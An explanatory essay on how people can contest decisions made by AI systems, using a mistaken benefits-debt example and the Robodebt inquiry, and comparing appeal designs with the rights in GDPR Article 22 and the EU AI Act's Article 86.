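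In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Kars Alfrink and colleagues propose designing AI systems from the start so that people can dispute their decisions. The design would include explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine how the system behaves. In a later study, they showed 17 civil servants a video of an imaginary city vehicle with cameras and AI that residents could challenge. The interviews suggested that the city would also need to involve residents and make sure its staff could respond to them.

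Suppose a benefits office's AI confuses two women with the same name, decides that one has undeclared wages, and demands A$2,000 from her. She would need six things to put this right.

She first needs to be told about the decision, before the office takes any money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments publish where they use automated decisions and explain in plain language how the process works. That helps, but a general statement on a website won't tell her that a machine has just made a decision about her.

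The reasons have to be specific enough for her to find the mistake. "Your income was above the limit" doesn't tell her what to dispute. If the letter says that the office counted A$900 from a bakery on 3 May, she will see the error immediately because she has never worked there. Since an AI's stated reasons may not match how it decided, the letter should also list the records it used.

She also needs evidence that only the office has, such as the full wage record and any known faults in the system. The commission wanted departments to make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. A simpler protection is to make the office prove the debt. The office would then have to produce the bakery's payroll record, which has someone else's date of birth on it, and could not rely on the AI's output alone.

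The reviewer must be independent, with no stake in the outcome. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on recovering debts is a poor judge of whether a debt exists, even if they took no part in the original decision.

That reviewer needs the power to suspend a decision as well as reverse it. The commission said that staff should generally not pursue a debt while the person disputes it. This delay costs very little, since waiting three months for A$2,000 at 5% interest costs the office A$25 if the debt turns out to be real. Continuing to pay a disputed benefit costs more, because the office may never recover the money, but stopping it may leave someone unable to pay the rent. A reviewer who can order a refund in six weeks is almost useless to a household without water. Nobody can reverse a dose of chlorine that people have already drunk, so the ability to contest decisions cannot replace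 the technical safeguards.

Finally, the office has to correct similar cases, including those of people who didn't appeal. Suppose the AI has made the same kind of mistake about 5,000 people and 10% of them appeal. A tribunal that always decides correctly would help 500 and leave 4,500 with false debts. Robodebt failed mainly at this step. The commission recommended that the benefits agency report significant tribunal rulings to senior officials, that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions, and that a public body audit automated decisions.

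A single AI could be much better than the arrangement it replaces at finding past mistakes. Once engineers have fixed the fault, the system can recheck every past decision, perhaps in a day, whereas forty separate offices would each have to accept the ruling and search their own files. But someone has to order the recheck, and the office that made the mistakes will often prefer not to know how many there were, so the tribunal should have the power to order it.

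Some evidence suggests that people value the chance to object. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues tested 267 people's reactions to an imaginary loan decision. Being able to contest the decision made the process seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. Human oversight had no detectable effect. But the experiment measured only how fair the process seemed, so an appeal system that never changed a decision might also do well. A better measure would be the share of wrong decisions that an office corrects and how long the corrections take.

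### An appeal to the same model

An office under pressure to save money might let the AI hear appeals against its own decisions. Suppose it has wrongly refused 500 claims and everyone appeals. In 450 cases, it misread a rule and will misread it again. The other 50 were random errors that it won't repeat. The AI would then correct 50 of its mistakes on appeal, while an official who gets 90% of the cases right would correct 450 of the 500.

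Only 10% of the appeals would succeed, and a minister could also present this as proof that the AI had been right in the other 90%. A rival company's model would catch more of the mistakes, but not those that both models make.

An appeal to the same model can still be useful when the claimant has new evidence. If the first decision was wrong because a payslip was missing, the AI can correct it within minutes, at any hour, while a tribunal might take months. Such an appeal is a reasonable first step, provided the claimant can skip it and go straight to a person.

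The human reviewer also needs protection from the AI's influence. Doctors become less accurate when an AI gives them a wrong suggestion, and a benefits reviewer who starts with the AI's reasoning may be misled just as easily. It would be safer for reviewers to decide from the original documents before seeing the AI's answer.

Having officials hear appeals against the AI's decisions need not take many staff in normal times. If the AI decides 10,000 claims a week, 2% of claimants appeal, and an official can hear 40 appeals a week, the office needs five officials. But if the AI makes a systematic mistake and 20% of claimants appeal, the office needs 50, and with only five the backlog grows by 1,800 cases a week. The office should treat a sudden rise in appeals as a warning, suspend the disputed decisions, and look for a shared cause before hearing the appeals one by one.

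### Rights in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

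The third exception matters most for a benefits office, because the office usually acts under a law. Article 22 requires that law to contain suitable safeguards but leaves the details to the legislature. The GDPR itself may therefore give someone refused a loan by an algorithm a clearer right to contest the decision than it gives someone refused benefits, although national law normally allows an appeal against a refusal of benefits.

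Adding a person at the end of an automated process doesn't always exempt an organisation from Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score counted as a decision itself if lenders relied heavily on it. In 2025, it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. But Article 22 doesn't require the organisation to use an independent reviewer, suspend the decision during a dispute, or correct similar cases. Britain has since loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most solely automated decisions as long as people can get human intervention and contest them.

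Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. The article expressly excludes the safety components of critical infrastructure.

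| Decision by an AI | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a benefits claim | Applies, but the safeguards depend on the law that authorises the decision | Applies |
| Cuts off a household for unpaid bills | Applies if no official really decides | Probably not, since no listed use fits |
| Chooses which district loses power | Probably not, since the decision concerns a place and not one person's data | Excluded if the AI is a safety component |
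| Sets the wrong chlorine dose | Does not apply | Excluded |

Article 86 of the EU AI Act would probably not have helped Robodebt's victims, even if the scheme had run in Europe. The Act's preamble says that its definition of AI should not cover systems that simply carry out rules written by people. The GDPR has no such limit, so its Article 22 could have applied to debts that no official checked.

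It is also unclear when Article 86 will have practical effect. The postponement of the Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 includes the rule that defines which systems count as high-risk. Article 86 is in another chapter, and its starting date of 2 August 2026 does not seem to have moved. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, so it may have little effect until the definition applies, and a claimant would be unwise to rely on it before then.

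Residents of a district that keeps losing power would have to use national law, by complaining to the energy regulator or asking a court to review the disconnection plan. They would have a better chance if the operator had to publish the order in which it disconnects districts and the reasons for that order.
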